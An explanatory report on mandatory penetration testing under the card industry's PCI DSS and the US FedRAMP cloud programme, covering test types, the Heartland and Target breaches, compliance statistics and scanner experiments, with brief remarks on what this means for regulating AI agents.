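# Mandatory Attack Testing in Payments, Government Cloud, Banking and Medical Devices: Its Record and Its Lessons for AI Agent Regulation

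## What attack tests are and how a rule can require them

Attack testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses a criminal could use. Many organisations do this by choice, but others have to. Payment card companies have required it by contract since 2004 for businesses that handle card data. The US government expects it of the cloud services its agencies use, and financial supervisors expect it of large banks. Makers of medical devices must meet a similar requirement before they can sell their products.

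A similar duty is an obvious option for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Its merit depends largely on what the older duties achieved, and sceptics suspect that organisations do much of this testing just to have a record of it.

### The kinds of test

Imagine an online ceramics shop with eight employees. It has a website with customer accounts and a checkout, a database of orders, an administration page where staff change prices and issue refunds, and an office network with email. An outside contractor built and maintains the site.

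The cheapest option for the shop is a vulnerability scan, an automated search for known weaknesses. In its short guide for merchants, *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security rules, recommends regular scans as a way to find and fix flaws promptly. The scanner contacts each server, identifies the software running there, and compares the version with a database of known flaws, but it does not try to break in. It might list the shop's web server as two versions out of date.

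*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as SP 800-115, describes the limits of scanning. Scanners often flag flaws that do not exist, miss flaws absent from their database, and grade each flaw on its own. Suppose the shop's login page reveals which usernames exist, and the administration page allows unlimited password guesses. A scanner might grade both flaws as minor, even though together they let a stranger issue refunds.

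A penetration test is an authorised attack, within an agreed scope, in which a person tries to show which weaknesses an attacker can exploit. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most such tests look for several flaws that together give more access than any one would alone. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes security checklists, says that vulnerability testing stops once it has found a weakness, while penetration testers exploit it to see how far they can get.

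The card industry has spent years repeating that a scan is not a penetration test. A 2008 supplement, *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, explained the difference. Its 2015 replacement, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance*, acknowledged that the difference still caused confusion. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a slide deck from the same council, Holloway and Bloomfield again asked whether a scan is the same as a penetration test and answered "No, it is not". The confusion matters for anyone writing a rule, because a company that buys a scan and files it as a penetration test appears to comply at a fraction of the price.

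A red team exercise is a simulated attack by a realistic adversary that also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. The shop's owner knows about it, but the staff do not. The testers have a goal, such as obtaining one fraudulent refund, and may reach it by phoning an employee or by breaking software. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing and note that testers must work slowly to stay unnoticed and leave many weaknesses unexamined because they take the simplest way in. The benefit is that the owner sees everyday security, with nobody on special alert. Banks face a demanding version, the threat-led penetration test (TLPT), which runs on live systems and bases its scenarios on intelligence about real attackers. A red team would be excessive for a shop where eight people sell bowls, since there is hardly a defending team to test.

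A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. The shop publishes which pages they may attack and pays according to the severity of what they find. This can bring in far more attackers than the shop could hire, but they choose where to look. A month without reports may therefore mean either that the code is sound or that nobody looked.

Continuous monitoring is the regular collection and review of security evidence, such as missing updates, logs and lists of accounts. In its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, NIST explains that "continuous" means only often enough to support decisions about risk. Monitoring doesn't have to include any attack, so the shop could monitor itself diligently for a year without anyone trying to guess a password on the administration page.

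### A penetration test from start to finish

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery. The shop also has to decide what to buy and then repair what the tester finds, so the work is easier to follow in seven steps.

The shop first sets the test's scope by listing its website, order database and administration page, but it forgets an old server it keeps as a spare. This happens often enough that the PCI Security Standards Council included it in a worked example, in which a clothing retailer with three online brands commissions a test. The tester searches public internet records and finds a backup site missing from the retailer's list. The retailer agrees to include the site, which turns out to lack the intrusion prevention that protects the main ones.

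The tester and the client then sign rules of engagement, which give the written permission without which the test would be a crime. The template in SP 800-115 has places for the permitted hours, the systems that testers must leave alone, the conditions for halting the test, the handling of captured data, and both sides' signatures. The clothing retailer allowed testing only outside peak hours and wanted a daily list of any fake orders. Both sides also agreed that the test would end once the tester had extracted data from a database or gained control of a web server.

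Two choices at this stage shape the result: how much to tell the tester and whether to relax automatic defences. Card-industry tests usually start with full or partial knowledge of the system, because a tester who starts with none spends paid days finding out what the client could have written down. The PCI Security Standards Council advises that automatic defences should not interfere with the test, since the aim is to learn whether the software behind them would hold if they failed. This makes sense for finding flaws, but it means that a bad result does not prove a real attacker would have got through, and a good result is little evidence of whether anyone would have noticed an attack.

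Next, the tester does reconnaissance: collecting staff names and domain records from public sources, finding out which services can be reached from the internet, and checking their versions against lists of known flaws. Much of this looks like a scan, and testers use scanners for it.

Then the tester attacks. The ceramics shop's login page reveals a valid username, and the tester finds the password after a few thousand guesses. The administration page accepts product photographs without checking the files, so the tester uploads a small program instead and the server runs it. The tester can now reach the order database. After each gain in access, the tester returns to discovery, which is the loop in the NIST diagram. The tester copies one record as proof and stops.

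The report describes the testers' route, grades each weakness and recommends remedies. The card industry's guidance explicitly rules out a bare list of vulnerabilities. A good report also covers causes. If three of the shop's findings come from missing updates, it identifies the underlying problem, which is that nobody has the job of installing them.

That difference starts to matter when the contractor repairs the flaw. The contractor can fix the photograph upload in an afternoon and leave the same mistake in the customer review form. Cross-site scripting, for example, is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that finding it in one part of an application may not reveal every other instance.

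Finally, in a retest, the tester repeats the attack to check the repair. Scarfone and colleagues say a retest verifies the repair only if it copies the original test. A cheaper option, they say, is for the staff responsible to sign a document listing what they have fixed, but this risks leaving the changes technically unverified. The clothing retailer had a proper retest and repaired all its high and medium findings within 90 days. Two findings graded low remained: the unprotected backup site, and a way to stall the shop with very slow requests. The guidance calls them "serious issues for a retailer" but says the retailer could get a clean report without fixing them, because they fell outside the card rules, which are meant to protect card data and leave keeping the shop open to the retailer.

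### Six parts of a testing duty

A rule can require all of this or almost none of it. Control CA-8 of SP 800-53 is close to the minimum. NIST tells organisations to conduct penetration testing but leaves the frequency and the systems blank. On the wording alone, an organisation could fill in "every five years" and "the public website". Independent testers and red team exercises are optional additions, and a separate control covers plans for repairing weaknesses.

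A complete duty settles six things. The table shows a loose and a tight way of settling each for the ceramics shop.

| Part of the duty | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | The systems the shop chooses to list | Every system from which an attacker could reach card data or refunds |
| Who tests | The contractor who built the site | A qualified tester with no part in building or running it |
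| How often, or after which changes | Once a year | Once a year, and before any new checkout or login goes live |
| What must be fixed | Whatever the shop considers serious | Every weakness that gave the tester access, by a set date, with a retest |
| Who sees the results | The owner | The owner and an outside body that can act on them |
| What follows from failure | Nothing, unless a breach occurs | A deadline, then restrictions on taking cards |

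A stricter rule about who may do the testing is not always better. The PCI Security Standards Council allows an employee to do it if that person is organisationally separate from those who manage the target. In a large firm, an insider who knows the systems may find more than an outsider would, but in a firm of eight people such separation hardly exists. Outside testers have a conflict of interest, because the firm chooses and pays them and may prefer one who finds little.

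How often to test involves a similar trade-off. Scarfone and colleagues thought a yearly penetration test might be enough, given its cost and the danger of damaging live systems. But a test covers only the system as it was that day. If the shop changes its code every week, most of what customers use by December will be untested. The card rules therefore also require a test after any "significant change". The council declines to define that phrase because environments differ too much, so the shop, which would pay for the test, decides whether a change is significant.

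It is easier to write a repair rule for scans than for penetration tests. Holloway and Bloomfield report that to pass the card industry's external scans, a merchant must fix every vulnerability that scores above 3.9 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Anyone can check whether a merchant has met that standard. A penetration test produces an account of how someone got in, so a rule has to say which findings the owner must act on.

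The last two parts conflict. A supervisor who never sees the report cannot tell a thorough test from a token one. But as Scarfone and colleagues point out, the report also shows how to break in, so each extra copy is a risk. And the more a bad result hurts the tested organization, the more reason it has to narrow the test's scope beforehand. A rule that punishes findings will probably produce fewer of them, however secure the systems are, so it is safer to punish failure to fix what the test finds.

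### Improvement or ritual

If a testing duty improves security, then over the years the same findings should come back less often, repairs should get faster, and there should be fewer incidents. If it has become a formality, organisations will hold the tests and file the reports while the same weaknesses return. SP 800-115 recommends recording the types of vulnerability, how often they occur and the average time to repair, which would show which of these is happening. The total number of findings is a less reliable guide, because it can fall when the organisation has become safer or when this year's tester was cheaper and had two days instead of five.

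The word "ritual" comes from Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, which examines why auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that it spread more because of political demands for accountability than because audits had been proven to work. Audits reassure people who cannot inspect the work themselves. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can check, and the resulting records can gradually stop reflecting the work they describe.

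The result is called symbolic compliance, which means meeting a rule on paper without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. Scarfone and colleagues describe a pure case, in which administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an assessment and generally put them back afterwards. The good result is accurate at the time of the test, but it is weak evidence of security during the rest of the year. Scarfone and colleagues suggest occasional unannounced tests as a remedy.

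How far Power's argument applies to attack testing is debatable. An auditor who reads a password policy depends on what the organisation has written down, whereas a tester who gets into the order database has shown that the defences failed, whatever the paperwork says. This is the best reason to expect more from attack tests than from audits in general. Attack testing can still become a ritual if the scope leaves out the weak server or nobody retests a repair. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, also concluded that auditing "may be value-enhancing", and Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, offered the 2019 model, which is built around the audit trail, as an answer to critics of the original thesis. Evidence is therefore needed to judge whether a particular testing duty adds value or becomes a ritual, including the studies of symbolic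 compliance discussed in a later section.

Counting breaches is an unreliable way to tell whether testing works, partly because breaches are rare. A single shop may go a decade without one whether it tests or not, and even a comparison of large groups may be inconclusive. Suppose that 2 in 100 untested shops suffer a breach each year and that testing halves the rate. Among 1,000 untested and 1,000 tested shops, the expected numbers of breaches in a year would be 20 and 10, respectively. Chance alone typically moves that gap of ten by five or six in either direction, so even this large an effect could fail an ordinary test of statistical significance.

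The counts also sometimes reflect things other than security. A shop that improves its logging discovers intrusions it would once have missed, so its record gets worse even though its security has improved. Criminals also change targets for reasons unrelated to any rule. Organisations that are required to test tend to hold the data criminals want, so they may suffer more attacks than untested organisations however well they defend themselves. Repeated findings and repair times avoid most of these problems, but they depend on tests for which the organisation often chose the scope and the tester.

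## Payment cards: the annual penetration test, 2004 to 2026

In December 2004 the major card companies merged their separate security programmes into one set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). One sentence required companies that handle card data to carry out a penetration test every year. That sentence has since grown into seven requirements. Published evidence shows that many companies let the testing lapse between assessments, but there is much less evidence on whether the tests made card data safer.

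### A rule that works by contract

PCI DSS is a private standard. According to Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, only a couple of US states had given it legal force, and elsewhere it binds companies through their contracts. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, knows the system well and earns money from it, because its security business assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches.

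A shop that wants to take cards needs an account with an acquirer, the bank that collects card payments on its behalf. The acquirer needs access to the networks of card brands such as Visa and Mastercard, and the brands make compliance a condition of access. The acquirer then puts the same condition into its contract with the shop. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the brands founded in 2006, writes the rules but does not enforce them. Its current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) leaves the brands and acquirers to decide who must comply and who must prove it.

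How a merchant proves compliance depends on how many card transactions it handles a year. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) sets out the levels that most card brands roughly follow. A merchant with more than six million transactions needs an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, who works for a council-approved firm. Between one and six million, the audit may be compulsory or optional. Below one million, the merchant can fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead. Merchants of every size need a quarterly external scan from an Approved Scanning Vendor, which the council also approves.

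Most merchants are small, so most face only the questionnaire and the scan. The ceramics shop would assess itself. If it hands its entire payment page to a processor, it can use the shortest questionnaire, which doesn't ask about penetration tests. If it stores card numbers in its own database, it must run the yearly test, but no assessor has to confirm that it did.

At a large merchant, the assessor follows the council's procedures by examining the scope and results of the latest penetration test and interviewing staff, but does not repeat the attack. The merchant chooses and pays both the tester and the assessor. The council approves assessors and scanning vendors, but Verizon pointed out in 2015 that nobody registered or vetted the companies that sold penetration tests, so scope and quality could vary widely between providers. The 2024 text still lets the merchant judge whether a tester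 is qualified, and suggests looking at certificates and past experience.

The penalties are also contractual. A company that refuses to comply can expect worse terms from its acquirer, or may lose the ability to take cards. Verizon adds that a company is likely to face significant penalty fees if it suffers a breach and is found to have fallen out of compliance. A company that tests badly and says little about it may therefore face no penalty until it is breached.

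### From one sentence to seven requirements

Under the original testing clause, Requirement 11.3, companies had to carry out penetration tests on their networks and applications at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change. A 2006 revision required separate tests of the network and the applications. Neither version prescribed a method, so a company could comply with a careful two-week attack or with little more than a scan.

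Version 3.0, published in November 2013, required companies to write and follow a testing methodology from July 2015. The methodology had to be based on an accepted industry approach and cover both networks and applications. Verizon called this a long-overdue move away from a "dark art", but thought the clause lacked rigour because a company could keep its costs down by writing an undemanding methodology.

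The same version introduced tests of network segmentation, which means dividing a network with barriers so that computers in one part cannot reach those in another. PCI DSS applies to the systems that store, process or transmit card data, known as the cardholder data environment, and to others that could affect their security. If a shop puts a firewall between its checkout servers and its office computers, the office computers may drop out of scope, and the shop then needs fewer controls and a smaller assessment. This saves money, so the shop has an incentive to declare the firewall sound. The new clause required testers to attack such barriers at least once a year and after any change to them, whether or not the company considered the change significant. This is probably the best-targeted part of the testing requirement, because it checks a claim from which the company profits.

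Version 3.2, released in April 2016, added requirements for service providers, companies such as payment processors that handle card data for others. Since February 2018 they have had to test their segmentation every six months instead of every year, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. The council reasons that service providers hold more card data, run larger networks that change more often, and can give an intruder a way into many other companies.

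Version 4.0 of March 2022 renumbered the clauses, and version 4.0.1 of June 2024 is the current text. Under the methodology rules in requirement 11.4.1, testers must work from both inside and outside the network and consider threats from the past 12 months, and the company must keep the results and repair records for at least a year. Requirements 11.4.2 and 11.4.3 set the yearly internal and external tests. Under 11.4.4, the company must fix exploitable weaknesses and retest to confirm the fixes. Requirements 11.4.5 and 11.4.6 cover the segmentation tests.

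Requirement 11.4.7 applies to providers whose customers share infrastructure, such as cloud hosts. A host may want to forbid all testing by customers for fear that one customer's tester will disrupt another's systems. Since the end of March 2025, it has had to either give customers prompt access to run their own tests or show them evidence that it has tested the infrastructure they use.

Set against the six parts of a testing duty, the current rules look like this:

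| Part of the duty | PCI DSS version 4.0.1 |
|---|---|
| What the test covers | The perimeter of the cardholder data environment, critical systems, and any segmentation |
| Who tests | A qualified employee or outsider who is organisationally independent |
| How often | Every 12 months and after significant changes; segmentation at service providers every six months |
| What the company must fix | Exploitable weaknesses, in line with the company's own assessment of risk, with a retest |
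| Who sees the results | The company and its assessor, if it has one; customers of shared hosts can ask for evidence |
| What follows from failure | The acquirer or card brand decides |

The rules on coverage and timing are fairly strict, but the repair rule leaves much to the company's judgement. The company ranks the findings of a penetration test itself, and the council advises it to consider how likely an attacker is to exploit each one and what other defences are in place. This advice is sensible, but it lets a company that is reluctant to make repairs rate an awkward finding as minor.

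The council gives good guidance on reading results. A penetration test has no pass or fail, it explains, and the best outcome is a list of weaknesses the company did not know about. The council considers a test that finds nothing to be more often a sign of a poor tester than of a secure company. An assessor who took that seriously would question every clean report, but the requirements do not oblige assessors to do so.

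Version 4.0 also lets a company comply through a "customised approach", meeting a requirement's stated objective by its own means instead of following the requirement to the letter. For the yearly tests, the objective is testing "as frequently as needed" to deal with new attacks and significant changes. This suits a company that tests every week, though in principle another company could use it to argue for testing less than once a year. The council does not allow the customised approach for quarterly external scans, so companies have less freedom over these cheap, automated checks than over penetration tests, which require skilled testers.

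In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* that the council's guidance on AI in payment environments asks for human approval when an agent's actions involve cardholder data. That approval limits what an agent can do but doesn't test whether an attacker can take control of it, and Requirements 11.4.1 to 11.4.7 have no clause specific to AI agents.

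### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, a US company that processed card payments for other businesses, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. Intruders had already broken into its corporate network by then. According to the US indictment of the hacker Albert Gonzalez, they got in around 26 December 2007 through SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. They later planted software in the payment system and stole about 130 million card numbers. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors that March and reinstated it after a new assessment. Under a 2010 settlement with Visa, Heartland agreed to pay card issuers up to $60 million.

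Target, a US retail chain, obtained its certificate in September 2013. About two months later, intruders entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They reached the tills and took the details of 40 million cards. Rahaman and colleagues cite the case as one reason to doubt how well the industry enforces its standard, and attribute the loss to insecure practices in Target's internal networks.

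Verizon carried out a penetration test for Target just after the breach, and the journalist Brian Krebs obtained the confidential report in 2015. The testers found nothing to stop them from moving from Target's core network to the tills. They reached one shop's tills through a deli scale in another shop. So a penetration test could find the weakness, although testers who arrive after a breach have a good idea where to look.

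At both companies, the intruders entered a part of the network with no card data and moved into the payment systems. Segmentation tests are meant to find such a route, but the clause requiring them appeared in November 2013, after Target had received its certificate in September. Neither company has published its earlier penetration tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers missed the route, never had it in scope, or reported it to managers who did nothing.

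The two cases show that a company can pass its assessment while there is a usable route to its card data and, in Heartland's case, while intruders are already in an adjacent network. They do not show how common this is. Many certified companies have had no known breach, and they receive little detailed coverage.

### How well companies keep up the testing

Verizon has published the longest series of figures on PCI DSS, beginning in 2010. Its data come from draft assessments that approved assessors carry out some months before a company's final annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures indicate how many kept their controls in place afterwards. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, contributed anonymised reports for Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

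| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

These companies are customers of the contributing firms and large enough to need or want a full assessment, so they are not a random sample. Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers and accepts that "bias undoubtedly exists". The sample has also shrunk. In 2018 Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year. The totals and percentages for later years imply only about 35 assessments in 2022 and about 65 in 2023.

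The early figures are also dated inconsistently. The 2015 report gives full compliance as 11.1% in 2013 and 20.0% in 2014, while Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) gives the same percentages for 2012 and 2013. Presumably one of the reports has the years wrong.

The table shows that the share of fully compliant companies fell by more than two thirds between 2015 and 2023, yet the average company was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2015. One missing control is enough to disqualify a company, so that share can fall sharply while security hardly changes. Verizon suggests that work on the move to version 4.0 distracted companies in 2023. That is plausible, but with so few assessments, some of the fall may be due to chance.

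Requirement 11, which covers security testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance among the 12 main requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 47.6% of companies met it in full. Besides penetration tests, it covers scans, intrusion detection, unauthorised wireless access points and changes to important files. Companies did worst on scanning, where 61.5% met the control, and second worst on penetration testing, where 67.7% did. About ten companies in the sample (15.4%) failed the check on whether they had corrected the weaknesses that testers found and confirmed the corrections with a retest.

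Full compliance with Requirement 11 shows no clear trend over the longer term. It was 9% in 2012, 33% in 2014, 71.9% in 2016 and 52.9% in 2022, according to successive Verizon reports. Both the mix of companies and the standard changed over that time.

Requirement 11 ranks low partly because it consists largely of tasks that a company must repeat by set deadlines. Encryption tends to stay in place once installed, whereas a company that forgets one quarterly scan has failed. According to the 2015 report, some companies missed scans because the employee who arranged them had left and nobody took over, or because managers thought a clean external scan made internal ones unnecessary. Others had done the scans but could no longer log in to a former vendor's website to retrieve the reports. These failures show that recurring duties lapse easily, but a company with a missing scan report is not necessarily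 easier to break into than one with complete records.

Companies also appear to concentrate their effort around assessments. In 2015 Verizon found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. In the slide deck *Beyond PCI*, Verizon consultant Breat draws compliance as peaks at the assessments with valleys between them, and warns that this gives "an illusion of security". Scarfone and colleagues described the same habit in system administrators.

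About 85% of companies could satisfy an assessor, months before the final deadline, that they had repaired and retested the weaknesses their testers found. This suggests that the duty does get weaknesses fixed, at least among companies that pay for a full assessment. Verizon's series records whether a company held its test and checked its repairs, but not what the testers found, how long the repairs took or whether the same weaknesses came back the next year. The evidence would be stronger with those details, because without them a thorough test and a token one both count as compliance.

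Verizon does not appear to have published comparable figures for version 4, so the effect of the newer clauses is unknown. Its *PCI DSS requirements for banks*, an undated page written after version 4.0.1 came out, still quotes the 14.3% from 2023. Breat's slides cite data from 2025 but also rely on the 2024 report.

### The claim that no compliant company suffers a breach

Defenders of the standard argue that certified companies such as Heartland and Target were not compliant when they were breached. Verizon reported in 2017 that it had investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and that none of the organisations was fully compliant at the time of the breach. A Visa executive had made the same argument in March 2009, soon after the Heartland breach. If they are right, the two companies' certificates were wrong or out of date, and the standard itself has never failed.

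Full compliance is very hard to achieve, so its absence is weak evidence. Verizon counts 252 detailed requirements in version 3.2.1. If a careful company had each requirement in place 99% of the time, and each lapsed independently of the rest, the chance that all 252 were in place on a given day would be about 8% (0.99^252). An investigator who arrived on a random day would find this company non-compliant 92% of the time, whether or not it had suffered a breach. To be fully compliant on even 78% of days, the company would need each requirement in place 99.9% of the time.

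This weakens the claim, but whether it explains finding no fully compliant company among nearly 300 breached ones depends on how often companies meet each requirement. Suppose that breaches strike companies regardless of compliance. If each requirement is in place 99% of the time, about 8% of companies are fully compliant at any time. About 24 of 300 breached companies should then be fully compliant, and finding none by chance would be practically impossible. If each requirement is in place 98% of the time, only 0.6% of companies are fully compliant, so the expected number is about two. Finding none would then happen roughly one time in six, which would make the claim unremarkable.

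It is also unrealistic to assume that controls lapse independently. In 2023 the average company lacked 4.5% of its controls. If lapses were independent, only about one company in 100,000 would have had every control in place, but 14.3% did. Lapses evidently cluster in badly run companies. Verizon's own assessment figures are therefore a better comparison for the breached companies. The lowest rate of full compliance in any year of the series was 7.5%, in 2012. At that rate, about 22 of 300 breached companies should have been compliant. The arithmetic alone therefore does not explain why none were, and something else must separate the breached companies from the assessed ones.

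One possible explanation is that compliance works. Another is the way investigators reach their verdict. An assessor has to look for lapses without knowing where they are, whereas an investigator can trace a successful attack backwards. PCI DSS covers patching, passwords, secure coding, firewalls, logs and much else, so almost any attack will involve something that a requirement was meant to prevent or detect. Once the investigator finds that lapse, the company is judged not to have been fully compliant. It is therefore hard to imagine a breach that could refute the claim. This is a reason to doubt it, especially as researchers who audited the text of PCI DSS found security gaps in the rules themselves, so one would expect an occasional breach even at a fully compliant company.

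In 2015, Verizon explained how its breach investigations differ from compliance assessments. Its investigators look for non-compliance rather than trying to confirm compliance. They also make only a broad judgement on each of the 12 main requirements, without checking every detail, and Verizon thought this would make breached companies look better than a full assessment would. This only partly answers the charge of hindsight, because a broad check may overlook many small lapses and still catch the one the intruder used, which is enough for a finding of non-compliance.

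The same report makes a more useful comparison, requirement by requirement, between the breached companies Verizon investigated in 2014 and the companies it assessed. The assessed companies did better by an average of 36 percentage points. Requirement 11 was met by 33% of assessed companies and 9% of breached ones. None of the breached companies met the requirement on maintaining secure software, which includes patching, or the one on logging and monitoring. The two groups differed little or not at all on secure configuration, encryption of data in transit and physical access.

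This is some evidence that companies that neglect testing suffer more breaches, but it can't show that testing is the reason. The assessed companies, which Verizon called a control group, were paying clients that had mostly been through the process before, and companies that pay for assessments probably also spend more on security in general. Hindsight affects these figures too, because an investigator who sees how an intruder got in and went unnoticed will naturally find fault with patching and logs. The gap for testing was also smaller than average, and Verizon picked out secure software as the requirement most closely linked to avoiding breaches.

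According to Verizon's 2017 report, passing an assessment means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during a period of "typically a week or two". A company can therefore pass every year and still learn after a breach that it had not been compliant, and face penalty fees as a result.

### What a passing scan is worth

Most merchants never meet an assessor, so the quarterly scan is the only outside check on their security. To test how much the scan catches, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop called BuggyCart and planted 35 flaws in it. Fourteen concerned the network, such as sending login details without encryption, seven were in the server's setup, and eight were in the web application. Scanners could be expected to find these 29. The other six concerned stored data, such as card numbers saved in readable form, which no external scan can detect.

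The researchers then bought scans from six services for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified versions of the shop that still had major flaws. Some services issued the certificate even though they had noticed a database open to the internet, which means automatic failure under the council's guidelines. None of the council-approved vendors detected the planted SQL injection flaws, the kind of weakness that had let intruders into Heartland more than a decade earlier.

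Part of this has a technical excuse. To find SQL injection from outside, a scanner usually has to send a site many odd requests, which may disrupt a working shop. The council confirmed this difficulty to the researchers, who also tried four general web scanners not designed for PCI DSS and found that they missed most of the same application flaws. But this difficulty does not excuse a service that finds a disqualifying flaw and certifies the site anyway. Scanning vendors have the same conflict of interest as outside testers, though the experiment cannot establish whether that was the motive.

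To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers wrote a scanner that sends few enough requests to be safe on live sites, and ran it on 1,203 online shops. It found at least one violation of PCI DSS at 94% of them, and at 86% it found a violation that should have disqualified the shop. A scanner that sends so few requests can check for only some kinds of flaw, so a fuller check would probably have found more.

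This experiment tested scans, not penetration tests or on-site audits. It is good evidence that the cheapest layer of the card industry's system certifies unsafe shops, but it doesn't show how well a skilled tester would have done against BuggyCart. Competent testers routinely look for some of the flaws that the scanners missed, and version 4.0.1 requires application tests to cover common coding flaws of this sort. The method could easily be applied to penetration tests. A card brand could plant flaws in a test shop, hire 20 penetration testing firms without telling them about the experiment, and publish how many flaws each one found. This would be a cheap way to learn how well the annual test finds flaws in a system where merchants judge their own testers.

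## US government cloud: yearly attack tests and monthly reports, 2011 to 2025

US federal agencies keep much of their email, case files and other records on cloud companies' computers. In 2011 the White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could share the work of checking those companies. FedRAMP requires a penetration test every year, as the card rules do. Unlike the card rules, it also gives the results to agencies, which can refuse the service, and requires companies to report their weaknesses every month. This should make token tests easier to catch, but agencies have not always read the reports, and FedRAMP approved at least one major product after its own reviewers said they lacked confidence in judging its security.

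### How a service gets approved

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, sometimes interpreting the same federal rules differently. FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times". The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, runs the programme. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

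Suppose a company runs an online booking service and a federal parks agency wants to use it for campsites. The company first decides whether a failure could do limited (Low), serious (Moderate), or severe or catastrophic (High) harm. A higher level requires more security controls from NIST's catalogue. Campsite bookings might be Moderate, while police records would usually be High.

The approval is based on four documents, described in FedRAMP's *Baseline Revision 5 Transition Plan* (2023). The company writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control. An outside assessor writes a plan for checking those explanations, then makes the checks and writes a report on the results. In a "plan of action and milestones", the company lists every weakness that is still open and says how it will deal with each one. The assessor usually comes from a FedRAMP-recognised firm, which the company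 hires and pays.

An official at the parks agency reads the documents and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no fixed pass mark, and the official can approve a service that still has open findings. FedRAMP's office then reviews the documents and lists the approved service on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace. Some older services instead got a provisional approval from a joint board of agencies, a route FedRAMP has since closed.

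Other agencies can then rely on the same assessment, though each still issues its own approval. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* describes approved services as available for reuse across the government. Assessors can also rely on earlier approvals. If the booking company rents servers from an approved cloud provider, its assessor assumes that the servers meet the rules and checks only what the booking company adds. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in one assessment can pass to every agency and service that relies on it.

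### The yearly penetration test

In its *Penetration Test Guidance*, FedRAMP (2022) requires a penetration test within the six months before the assessor submits its report, and another at least every 12 months after approval. The testers must try six routes, which FedRAMP calls mandatory attack vectors. For the booking service, they would be:

- from the internet into the company's own offices, by sending deceptive emails to the staff who run the service;
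- from the internet into the booking service;
- from a customer's account into the systems that the company uses to manage the service;
- from one customer's account into another's, such as from a ski resort's bookings into the parks agency's;
- from the mobile app into the service;
- from any software that customers install on their own machines into the service.

The conditions favour the tester. The company must open its live service to attack, because test copies are rarely identical to it. It supplies two full customer accounts and lets the tester use the highest permissions a customer can have. As in the card industry's tests, it also switches off or bypasses firewalls and email filters that might block the tests. In the email test, an employee who types anything into the fake login page fails, even if the password is made up. The assessor reports totals and employees' job roles but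 not their names.

The company has less control over the test's scope than a merchant has under PCI DSS. An agency official must approve the rules of engagement before the test starts. A company with no mobile app can leave out the mobile attack route. To omit a route that does apply, it needs a written reason and the official's consent, and the assessor may record a refusal to test the route as a high-risk finding. Testers must tell the official and the company's managers about any critical weakness as soon as they find it. Their report must explain how several weaknesses could be combined in one attack.

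The *Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (FedRAMP, 2018) called for another penetration test after a significant change, a term that the card industry's council declines to define. The *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (FedRAMP, 2025) sorts such changes into three types. Routine patching needs no approval from the agency. An "adaptive" change, such as replacing one database product with a similar one, needs approval and some checking by an assessor. So does a "transformative" change, which alters the risks of the service. Adding an AI feature that handles federal data in a new way is transformative, while adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it exposes no data to new services. The company proposes the type, but the agency has to agree, which is an improvement on letting the company that pays for the test decide alone.

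When the White House budget office asked for comments on a draft of the guidance, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that fixed attack routes encourage a checklist approach. It preferred goals based on what the service does. For the booking service, a goal might be to send a camper's refund to the wrong account. The objection is reasonable, but a company that wants an easy test could choose easy goals, whereas it cannot quietly drop a route from a fixed list. The list works better as a minimum, with goals added, and FedRAMP already lets assessors add their own routes.

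MITRE's point about detection is harder to answer. According to the guidance, a penetration test may evaluate how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack, but MITRE found no instructions for doing so. The 2018 guide also specifies "announced" tests, so the defenders know when to expect one. MITRE objected to waiting 12 months between tests and wanted options for more frequent attacks, including automated ones. It also warned that a firm may appear to have a conflict of interest when it attacks a service it earlier helped win approval.

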